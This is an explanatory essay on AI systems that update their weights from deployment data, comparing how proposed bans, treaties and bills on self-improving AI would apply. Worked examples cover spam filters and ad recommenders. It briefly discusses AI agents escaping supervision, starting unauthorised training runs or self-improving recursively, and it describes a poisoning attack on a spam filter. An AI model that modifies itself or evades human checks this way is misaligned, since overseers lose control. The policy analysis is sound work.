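# Weight updates from deployment data and bans on AI self-modification

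## Model weights, training signals and learning after release

Learning after release means changing an AI system's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its behaviour, with data from people's use of the system. Some advertising systems, spam filters, chatbots and coding assistants already learn this way. Several groups have proposed banning or restricting AI systems that improve or modify themselves. The meaning of "modify themselves" determines whether such a ban would cover a spam filter that retrains on its users' corrections. The possible meanings are hard to tell apart without some knowledge of how training works.

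### Weights and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and a large language model has billions of them. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines them similarly. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a model weight is a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

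Nobody picks these values by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary numbers and corrects them a little at a time. Each correction needs a loss function, a formula that turns the model's error on some examples into a single number. The procedure then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write the step in a form that simplifies to

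$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} - \eta_k \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(k)}; \mathcal{B}^{(k)})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together, k counts the steps, B is a small batch of examples and L is the loss. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

A model with a single weight, w, might predict how many minutes a reader will spend on an article by multiplying the article's length in pages by w. If w is 0.5, the model predicts 1 minute for a two-page article. If the reader stays for 3 minutes, the squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. At a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The model now predicts 1.8 minutes for the same article, and the loss drops to 1.44. A learning rate of 0.5 would have raised the weight to 4.5, the prediction to 9 minutes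 and the loss to 36, which is why engineers keep the steps small.

The reader's 3 minutes are the training signal, the information the procedure uses to determine which way to move the weight. They are also deployment data because they record what a person did with a released product. The procedure would calculate the same update if a developer had bought the figure before launch.

For many tasks there is no single right answer to compare with. Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the model produce an answer, giving the answer a score (the reward) and making well-scored answers more likely. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, takes the step

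$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, r(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

in which π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. A reward of +1 pushes the weights towards giving that answer again, and a reward of −1 pushes them away from it.

### Frozen and updated models

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Releasing a model means putting one checkpoint into service. If an update makes the model worse, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

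A model frozen at release keeps the same weights while it is in service. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing Claude model ID and releases any updated version under a new ID. Customers may still notice small differences in behaviour, because Anthropic can change the software around the model, including safety classifiers and request-routing logic.

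Freezing also keeps a model's test results valid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, notes that a released checkpoint accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make the model misbehave and, increasingly, approval from outside bodies. All of these refer to one exact set of weights. According to the paper, the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of that certification, ahead of the cost of computing time.

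A frozen model can still take in new information through its prompt, the text it receives with each request, but the effect lasts only while the text is there. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logged conversations, a model that can see a user's complaint may work out how to improve its previous answer, but the improvement disappears once the complaint is out of view. A weight update is meant to make the improvement last. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares learning through weights with learning through the prompt. The researchers train a model on twenty facts, one after another, so each update starts from weights changed by the earlier ones. They then ask questions without supplying the facts, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. For comparison,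 they put the relevant fact in the prompt of the original model.

Parts of an AI system other than its weights can also change permanently. Ren and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. An agent that writes a note into its memory and acts on it a week later has changed durably, even though its weights are the same. Some weight changes, however, are temporary. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define test-time training as updating weights during deployment to suit the current query or session. They note that these updates last for a session, while changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

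Systems that update their weights after release differ in how often they do so. Online learning updates the model continually as new data arrive, whereas ordinary training runs once over a fixed dataset. Two well-known problems with online learning are that the data drift away from what the model learned on, and that new learning can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ren and colleagues list the usual remedies: replaying old examples among the new ones, penalising large changes to the weights, training only a small share of the weights, and keeping numbered versions to fall back on.

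Training data are on-policy if they come from the same version of the model that is being updated, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as an older version, a different model or a human expert. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes this from whether learning is online or offline, which depends on whether training keeps collecting data or uses a fixed dataset. Under the definitions in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), an answer that the model produced in one round of training is on-policy in that round and off-policy in every later one. A log of customers' conversations is therefore on-policy only until the first update, and a company that wants more on-policy data from customers has to release the new version to them and collect again. This can be worthwhile because on-policy methods tend to be more stable, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement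 and Imitation Learning* (2025), although off-policy methods can reuse the same data many times.

Three practices raise the question of self-modification most directly. Personal fine-tuning trains a model, or a small set of weights added to it, on one user's data to suit that user. Reinforcement learning from live users converts what users do with a model's answers into rewards and adjusts the weights to increase those rewards. Rolling continued pretraining repeatedly trains a language model on large amounts of newly collected text, using the same next-word prediction task as its original pretraining.

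### How a system's output enters its own training signal

A model can learn after release from data that its own output has not affected. For example, a company might train a legal assistant on new court rulings that judges wrote unaided. Often, though, the system's output does affect its later training, and it can do so in three roles.

One role of the model is to select what the developer observes. Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 loan applicants and the bank lends to 600 of them. The bank will find out which of the 600 repay, but never whether the other 400 would have. The repayment records come from people's own conduct, but the model's earlier decisions determined which records exist. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an ML model feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They also give the examples of hiring, where an employer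 learns about the skills of the people it hired, and policing, where police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Retraining creates this kind of loop only if the model's decisions control which cases enter the dataset.

A model's outputs can also change the behaviour it is used to predict. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, the borrower becomes more likely to default. If the bank then retrains the model on the result, the model's prediction has helped to produce the evidence that confirms it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the same pattern in house prices, where predictions influence the market and the market then influences later predictions. In these cases the training signal still comes from human behaviour, which the system has influenced.

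A model's output can also be the behaviour that somebody scores. The model writes an answer, the user accepts it, edits it or complains, and the developer turns that reaction into a reward. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* represents each exchange as the user's task, the answer in the log and the user's next message. Training needs the answer because the reward attaches to it, but the judgement comes from outside the model, either from a person or from automatic tests that run the model's code and report whether it works. Users' reactions are messier than test results. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, a single message may imply several changes, each right under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

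A system's output comes closest to being the whole training signal when the system also supplies the target or the score. Ren and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, examples that a model writes and then trains on, from evaluative feedback, where the model grades or criticises candidate answers. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a maths problem twenty times and then train it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. This works to the extent that correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time. When the model is confidently wrong, it may repeat the same mistake across the twenty attempts, and the training will reinforce it. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and they observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked sources.

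A model's output can become a training target without anyone intending it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined what happens when past model outputs influence later training data, as they do when developers gather text from an internet that includes those outputs. In rolling continued pretraining, a model may learn to predict a paragraph that an earlier chatbot wrote last year.

The roles overlap in practice. Many developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second network to imitate the raters, and use it to score millions of further answers. Whether the second network counts as part of "the system" depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues count such training as self-improvement either way, because the model's own behaviour generates the data.

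### Three candidate tests and five facts

Researchers define self-improvement by different features of an update. In the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) requires that a system keep writing new knowledge into its weights without losing old abilities, generate its own training signal and gain more from it than it would from existing human data, and choose its own learning algorithm. Ren and colleagues require a lasting change that results from the system's own operation, and they include changes to prompts and memory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that starts with self-modification that need not improve anything, as in computer viruses that rewrite their own code. The next level is systems that perform better within a fixed framework, followed by systems that get better at improving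 themselves.

A ban could turn on any of these features. Three tests isolate one each.

Under the weight-change test, a system modifies itself if its weights change after release. Anyone applying the test has to know when the system was released and which numbers count as weights. This includes knowing whether to count small sets of weights added to the model, and parameters that change only while the model answers one question.

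Under the own-output test, a system modifies itself if its outputs produce the training signal. Those outputs can determine what the developer observes, be the behaviour that somebody scores, or supply the target or score. The drafter has to decide which of these roles are enough to count as self-modification.

The capability-gain test bans an update if it makes the system more capable by more than a set amount. It needs a measure of capability, a limit on the gain, and a baseline. The choice of measure matters because, as Chen and colleagues say in their definition of self-improvement, "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

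Applying the tests to a real product takes five facts about it:

- What changes, and whether the change persists. It may affect the main weights, an added set or some temporary state, and it may last for one answer or until the next version.
- Who starts the update: an engineer, a timetable that an engineer set, a user or the system itself.
- Where the training signal comes from, and which role the system's own output plays in it.
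- How large the measured gain is, and on what measure.
- Whether anyone tests the new version before people use it. A person may review each change, or an automatic signal may drive the changes while people audit the results and control release, or the system may validate and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed fall into the middle arrangement, with an automatic signal and a human audit.

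## What proposed bans on self-improving AI say

Public declarations calling for a ban on self-improving AI do not define self-improvement. Draft treaties and bills define their terms at length, but they mostly regulate the amount of computation in a training run, the automation of AI research, or how capable a system is, rather than self-improvement itself. These proposals differ greatly in how they would affect learning after release. A spam filter that retrains every night on its users' corrections is a simple case for comparing them.

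### Understood algorithms and closed loops

The idea of a powerful AI that does not modify itself is older than these texts. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a strategy in which people build the first very powerful AI from algorithms they understand. The AI does not modify itself extensively, and its advantage might come from running on a very large computer cluster. The builders give up whatever capability the AI could have gained by improving itself, and nobody knows how much that would be.

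A rule against self-modification may also be hard to enforce. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI might likewise build outside tools to do some of its thinking differently, and its supervisors might miss some cases.

In the discussion under the article, one participant grants that gradient descent could be defined as a network "improving itself", but argues that in current systems it does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. By that standard the spam filter does not improve itself in the relevant sense, because its engineers wrote the learning procedure, which stays the same. The standard fits large language models less well, since people understand the training procedure far better than the weights it produces. Another participant sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI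 systems designing AI. A third asks how to classify an agent that keeps finding better features of its data and training itself on them. Nobody replied, although the example resembles products that now learn after release.

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley proposes a restriction based on feedback. An open-loop paperclip machine follows its plan even when it makes fewer paperclips than it could, while a closed-loop machine can detect the shortfall and change what it does. Worley would restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, and guesses that this would make the world perhaps 20% safer. The restriction would apply to the spam filter if it retrained automatically, but probably not if an engineer checked each update before it took effect, even if the weights were exactly the same.

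Worley lists several problems with the idea. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when joined. A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through its memory or prompt. One commenter suggested a narrower definition, under which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the output against an objective goes back into the system. A chatbot that trains on users' ratings would then be closed-loop, but one that only rereads its earlier answers would not.

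Industrial control raises a further difficulty. According to a comment on Worley's proposal, factories have used neural networks in closed-loop controllers since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and advanced heating systems also depend on feedback. Engineers already cap how far and how fast such a controller can change a setting, without requiring a person to approve each change.

### Red lines on self-improvement

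The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which leading scientists from China, North America and elsewhere agree on joint statements. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from an IDAIS meeting in Beijing, says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. This restriction also covers AI systems creating new ones of similar or greater ability.

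The wording concerns what a system is able to do, so a system could violate it before changing anything. It requires human assistance as well as approval, which seems to mean that a person must take part in the improvement and not merely permit it. It sets no minimum size for the improvement. It also does not mention weights, so it would cover an agent that improved by rewriting its own instructions.

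Whether the spam filter complies depends on what counts as approval. The engineer who wrote the retraining schedule approved the process and built the tools for it, but never looked at the individual updates. If that approval covers every update, almost every product that learns after release complies. If each update needs its own approval, a system that retrains every few hours must have someone on duty around the clock.

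*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. The paper came out of a two-day workshop whose 20 participants agreed on two levels of AI capability and on safeguards that developers should have in place before AI reaches them, but did not define approval.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point at which the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

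AI agents cross Threshold Two if they can quickly give themselves or other systems catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before agents cross this threshold, developers should have secured their software against theft and be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks.

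Clymer and colleagues describe two routes to Threshold Two, both of which they call speculative. One of them, "recursive learning", involves weight updates. A model generates training data, trains on it and becomes better at generating more, while the learning mechanism stays fixed. The danger is how fast the model improves. Clymer and colleagues present the thresholds as communication tools, so they don't ban anything or bind any company.

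The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One example it gives is a ban on AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign attributes this line to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording is looser than in the IDAIS statement because "significantly" exempts small gains and human assistance is no longer required. A spam filter's nightly update would rarely be significant, and even if it were, a company's general permission might count as authorization. The campaign does not endorse this or any other specific red line, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It hoped that a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers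 would lead to negotiations by the end of 2026.

Two declarations give humans different roles in AI self-improvement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, would bar developers from designing systems that can "autonomously self-improve". It contains no exception for improvements that a person has approved, although approval might make an improvement non-autonomous. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" only where people cannot monitor the system and, if needed, halt it. A company could therefore let a model retrain itself without approving any update, provided that it could monitor and stop the process. "Recursive" narrows the target further if it means that each improvement helps to produce the next one. On that reading,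 a spam filter that gets better at recognising spam would not count, because it does not get better at training spam filters.

IDAIS has since concentrated on other dangers. The statement from its fifth meeting, in London, was mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

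### A treaty based on computing power

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has proposed limiting how much AI systems can be trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI progress before systems can automate AI research. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a draft treaty with the same main limits.

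Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters with gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play all count. This definition is close to the weight-change test. It covers the spam filter's nightly update, training a small set of added weights on one user's messages, and adjusting parameters while a model answers a question. It applies regardless of who starts the run, where the training signal comes from or whether anyone approved it.

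The draft's limits on training do not cover prompting. Article II also defines "methods used to create frontier models", and expressly excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, giving prompting as the example. An agent that improves by rewriting its own instructions or adding to a memory file is not training, regardless of how much it improves.

Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft sets limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that make up a training run. The limit is lower for post-training, any training after a model's initial pretraining. Training a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to further training of every AI product now in service.

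| Computation in one run | Pretraining | Post-training | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report in advance | Report in advance | 7 to 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance | Banned | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned | More than 2 years |

The times assume each chip runs at the full speed given in Article II, 990 trillion operations per second, but real training is slower. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are the most computing power anyone could keep in one place outside monitored facilities. A company with such a cluster could train for a week at a time without reporting anything, and a spam filter needs far less training than that.

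A training run in the reporting range needs approval from the ISIA, the treaty's international agency. The developer's government submits the training code and an estimate of the computation, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run can go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency can also request checkpoints and pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. A month's wait would make it hard to keep a model current with large updates from fresh user data, but the agency can approve small changes to a training procedure in advance.

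The draft also lets the agency's Executive Council exempt specific activities by a two-thirds vote. Article IV mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption can permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs that would otherwise need review.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They cite estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. A single post-training run could use at most about one-fortieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

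Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data make models more capable at the same amount of computation, so Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft restricts research as well. It applies to improvements in the methods used to create frontier models if they would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. Under Article II, these methods include data generation, data curation and reinforcement learning algorithms. A company could keep every update below 10²² FLOP and still face monitoring, or a ban, for inventing a better way to turn its users' reactions into rewards. The rule applies whether a person or an AI finds the improvement.

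Articles II and IV contain no rule for deciding when a series of small updates counts as one training run. This matters for Cursor's coding models, which the company retrains every few hours on data from live users.

### The dispute over "found systems"

The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, and one of its conditions is that AIs must not improve other AIs. This condition applies only when the AI doing the improving is a "found system", meaning one found by a mathematical optimisation process, such as gradient descent, rather than written by people. The term covers a neural network trained to recognise spam but not a hand-written chess program.

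The term was meant to make the plan's condition less burdensome. A critic had complained that a ban on AIs improving AIs would address few additional dangers, and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The reply was that the plan's definition leaves most harmless software alone and affects only a very small subset of AI activities. An obvious objection to this reply was that the condition would still be burdensome, because ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems run on weights found by gradient descent.

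The objection seems right about the scope of the term, since found systems include most of what people now call AI, even if they may be a small share of all software. The paper's defence is stronger if the ban applies only when one found system improves another. The ban would then allow the spam filter, because its users supply the corrections and hand-written code carries out the gradient steps. Read literally, though, it would forbid a developer from using a second trained network to score a chatbot's answers, as many developers do, even if engineers designed the whole process and tested the result before release.

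### Three bills from 2026

The terms "self-modification" and "self-improvement" do not appear in Articles II, IV or VIII of the treaty draft, in ControlAI's draft of a British bill, or in the official summary of the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act uses "self-improving" only in its title.

The British proposal, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit AI systems that could seriously damage the country's security by overpowering or evading authorities such as the armed forces and the police. The bill defines an AI system much more broadly, though meeting the definition is not an offence. The definition covers any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or its environment in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That probably includes a spam filter, and perhaps a chatbot with frozen weights,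 since it adapts its replies to each conversation.

The part of the draft closest to a ban on self-improvement covers "automated AI research and development". It would make it an offence to intentionally engage in activities aimed at enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". The draft's list of AI research and development work includes generating training signals to improve AI systems and designing their feedback or reward mechanisms. An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods of the work, and no person has specified or approved those goals or methods before each material stage.

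The spam filter's engineers decided in advance what it trains for and how, as did the developer of a chatbot that converts users' ratings into rewards by a fixed formula. The ban would reach a developer who set out to build a system that redesigned its own reward and then trained on it without anyone's approval. It would allow weights to change thousands of times under a procedure that people had approved. The draft therefore specifies what a person must approve more exactly than the IDAIS statement does, but it does not define a "material stage", so a court would have to decide whether each new batch of user data begins one.

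The draft also contains something like a capability-gain test, limited to four skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful actions, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, which the draft defines as gains that an expert would consider meaningful on the available evidence. The precautions must include measures to keep training and fine-tuning from rewarding such skills. An improvement in spam detection would not count, but a chatbot that learned from users' approval might be covered if the training made it better at talking people into seriously harmful actions.

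ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with drafting support, would ban automated AI research. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 and told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government sponsorship very rarely become law. The government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

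In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One definition covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks, whether a person or the system itself could do the modifying. The other covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions depend on the level of capability a system reaches, whereas a capability-gain test measures how much an update adds. The ban could therefore prohibit a small improvement to a strong model while allowing an enormous improvement to a weak one.

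The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. The summary does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a company could keep retraining an existing chatbot on its users' ratings during the pause. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals. On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as forthcoming.

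The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would set conditions on agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests advanced AI systems before release. It would not ban anything. NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped research or develop the new system. This could include an estimate of how much of that work happened without human review. The tests would also have to examine whether the system can do AI research and development autonomously. The bill would not require a developer that signed no agreement to disclose anything.

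George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. PRIA's legislation-tracking page, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists it as H.R. 10180, with Harrigan as the only cosponsor since 27 August 2026. In the press release *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides warns of what could happen when people "let machines train machines". The release presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

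The disclosure rule covers AI that helped "facilitate or conduct" research or development. An AI agent that designed training experiments for its successor clearly fits. A chatbot whose logged answers became training data for the next version is a harder case, because it supplied material for development without doing any research.

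## Advertising, recommendation and spam filters that learn continuously

Products have adjusted their own parameters in response to use for more than twenty years. At the end of 2002, Graham counted more than 30 statistical spam filters, which learn from mail people have already sorted (*Will Filters Kill Spam?*, 2002). Online advertising adopted continual learning on a much larger scale, and the systems that choose videos for hundreds of millions of people now receive new weights throughout the day. None of these systems has improved itself out of control, which is an argument against banning weight changes as such. The strength of this argument depends on what the systems learn and what they can do with it.

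### Counting words in junk mail

The simplest filter that Graham describes needs no neural network. Users put their spam in a separate folder, and at intervals a program compares how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail. If a word w occurs in s of S spam messages and in h of H legitimate ones, its spam probability is

$$p(w) = \frac{s/S}{s/S + h/H}$$

In Graham's example, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 other messages, which gives it a probability of 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

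$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

Graham treats anything above 0.9 as spam.

Suppose a new user has 9 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones. "Prize" occurs in 2 of the spams and 1 legitimate message, so its spam probability is 0.69. "Claim" occurs in 3 spams and 1 legitimate message, which gives 0.77. A new message with these as its only informative words has a combined probability of 0.88, so it goes to the inbox, and the user marks it as spam. "Prize" now occurs in 3 of 10 spams and "claim" in 4 of 10, which raises their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.80. The next message with the same two words scores 0.92 and goes to the spam folder.

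One click has permanently changed the filter's behaviour, but each click has less effect as mail accumulates. In Graham's larger collection, one more spam containing "cash" would raise that word's probability only from 0.9709 to 0.9710.

These probabilities are parameters that the program learns from data by counting, without gradient steps. A ban that mentioned only neural networks would therefore not cover this filter. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website might cover it, because its definition of training includes "other search or learning methods".

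In an earlier essay, *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham argued that each user should have a personal filter and two delete buttons, one for spam. Graham's legitimate mail often contained the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam did, so the word worked almost like a password. Personal filters would also be harder for spammers to get past, because a message written to fool one might fail against another.

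The email program Thunderbird still works much like this. In a blog post, Thunderbird (2024) described its filter's method as one of the oldest around. According to Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages*, users train the filter by marking messages as junk or not junk, and just deleting a message does not train it. Mozilla recommends training it regularly because junk mail keeps changing.

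Anyone who can send a user email can also influence what the filter learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attack emails contained large numbers of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter associated the words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Attack emails amounting to 1% of the training messages were enough to make the filter useless. The paper's better defence was a small version of testing an update before release. It measured how each message would affect the filter and left out of the training data any that did substantial damage.

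### Updating a model after every click

When someone searches on Google, an auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price. One important input is the probability that the person will click each ad. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the system that Google used to estimate it. The model has a single layer with billions of weights, most of which have no bearing on any particular ad. For each ad, a list of numbers x describes the search, the ad's text and other details, and the model computes

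$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_t \cdot x_t}}$$

where w stands for the weights and t counts the examples. The person then clicks (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the basic update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,(p_t - y_t)\,x_t$$

This is a gradient step on a single example. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the step changes only the weights of features present in the example.

Suppose an ad has two features, each with the value 1, and their weights add up to −2. The model predicts a click with probability 0.119. If the person clicks, each weight rises by 0.088 at a learning rate of 0.1, and the prediction for the same ad becomes 0.139. If the person ignores the ad, each weight falls by 0.012 and the prediction drops to 0.117. An unexpected click therefore changes the weights much more than an expected non-click.

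Google's engineers improved on this rule by using a variant called FTRL-Proximal, which saves memory by setting many weights to exactly zero. They also gave each weight its own learning rate, so that a weight for a rare feature could keep changing quickly after the weights for common features had stabilized. Separate learning rates reduced the model's ranking error by 11.2%, and McMahan and colleagues considered even a 1% reduction large in this business. The engineers designed both changes, and the click model could not have made either itself.

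Facebook also improved its advertising system, which served more than 750 million daily users at the time, by redesigning its model. Combining decision trees with logistic regression, the kind of model Google used, outperformed either method alone by more than 3%, according to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014).

### What faster updates buy

People's interests change, new videos appear and old ones become less relevant, so a recommender that stops learning gets worse. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) measured how much frequent updates help a recommendation system of the same name, built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system collects users' clicks and likes, trains on them as they arrive, and copies the new parameters to the machines that serve recommendations.

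Most of Monolith's parameters are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. Only a small share of them change in a typical minute of training, so the system can send out only the changed ones every minute or so instead of copying the whole model, which is several terabytes. The remaining weights change more slowly, and ByteDance updates them once a day, when traffic is low.

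Liu and colleagues simulated different update intervals with a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two days into small portions and tested the model on each portion before training on it. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one, which would be 50% if the model guessed.

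| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Going from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, while going from one hour to half an hour added only 0.02. The benefit was much larger in a seven-day live experiment on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training.

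The advantage in that live test did not build up over the week. It was 14.4% on the first day, peaked on the fifth, and was 15.2% on the seventh. If each update had made later updates more effective, the gap should have widened. A week is a short time, but the result suggests that frequent updates mainly keep a model current. This complicates the capability-gain test, because a freshly updated model may look far more capable than one that has fallen behind, even if it is no better at its job than it was a week earlier.

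Companies have since shortened the delay further. According to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), new parameters took three to six hours to reach Meta's recommenders in 2021 and about a minute by 2025, in a system that handles about 20,000 models. To store and send less data, Meta may send out only the most important tenth of a model's parameters. A model can run for half an hour with some parts old and others new, which does not harm the predictions of many of Meta's recommenders. Users may therefore get a combination of old and new parts that no one has tested as a whole.

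Meta lets the teams that own its models choose how much testing an update gets. With the most careful option, validation takes tens of minutes, and the update then runs on 10% of the serving machines for another 15 minutes while it is monitored for problems. The fastest option releases updates in real time after basic sanity checks and relies on detecting and reversing failures quickly. Releasing updates this fast makes sense if bad ones are rare and do little lasting damage, which is probably true for a ranker that shows poor videos for two minutes.

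### Recommenders built like language models

Until recently, most recommenders scored items from a catalogue. Newer "generative" recommenders produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. An early piece might narrow the choice to smartphones, and a later one to a particular phone.

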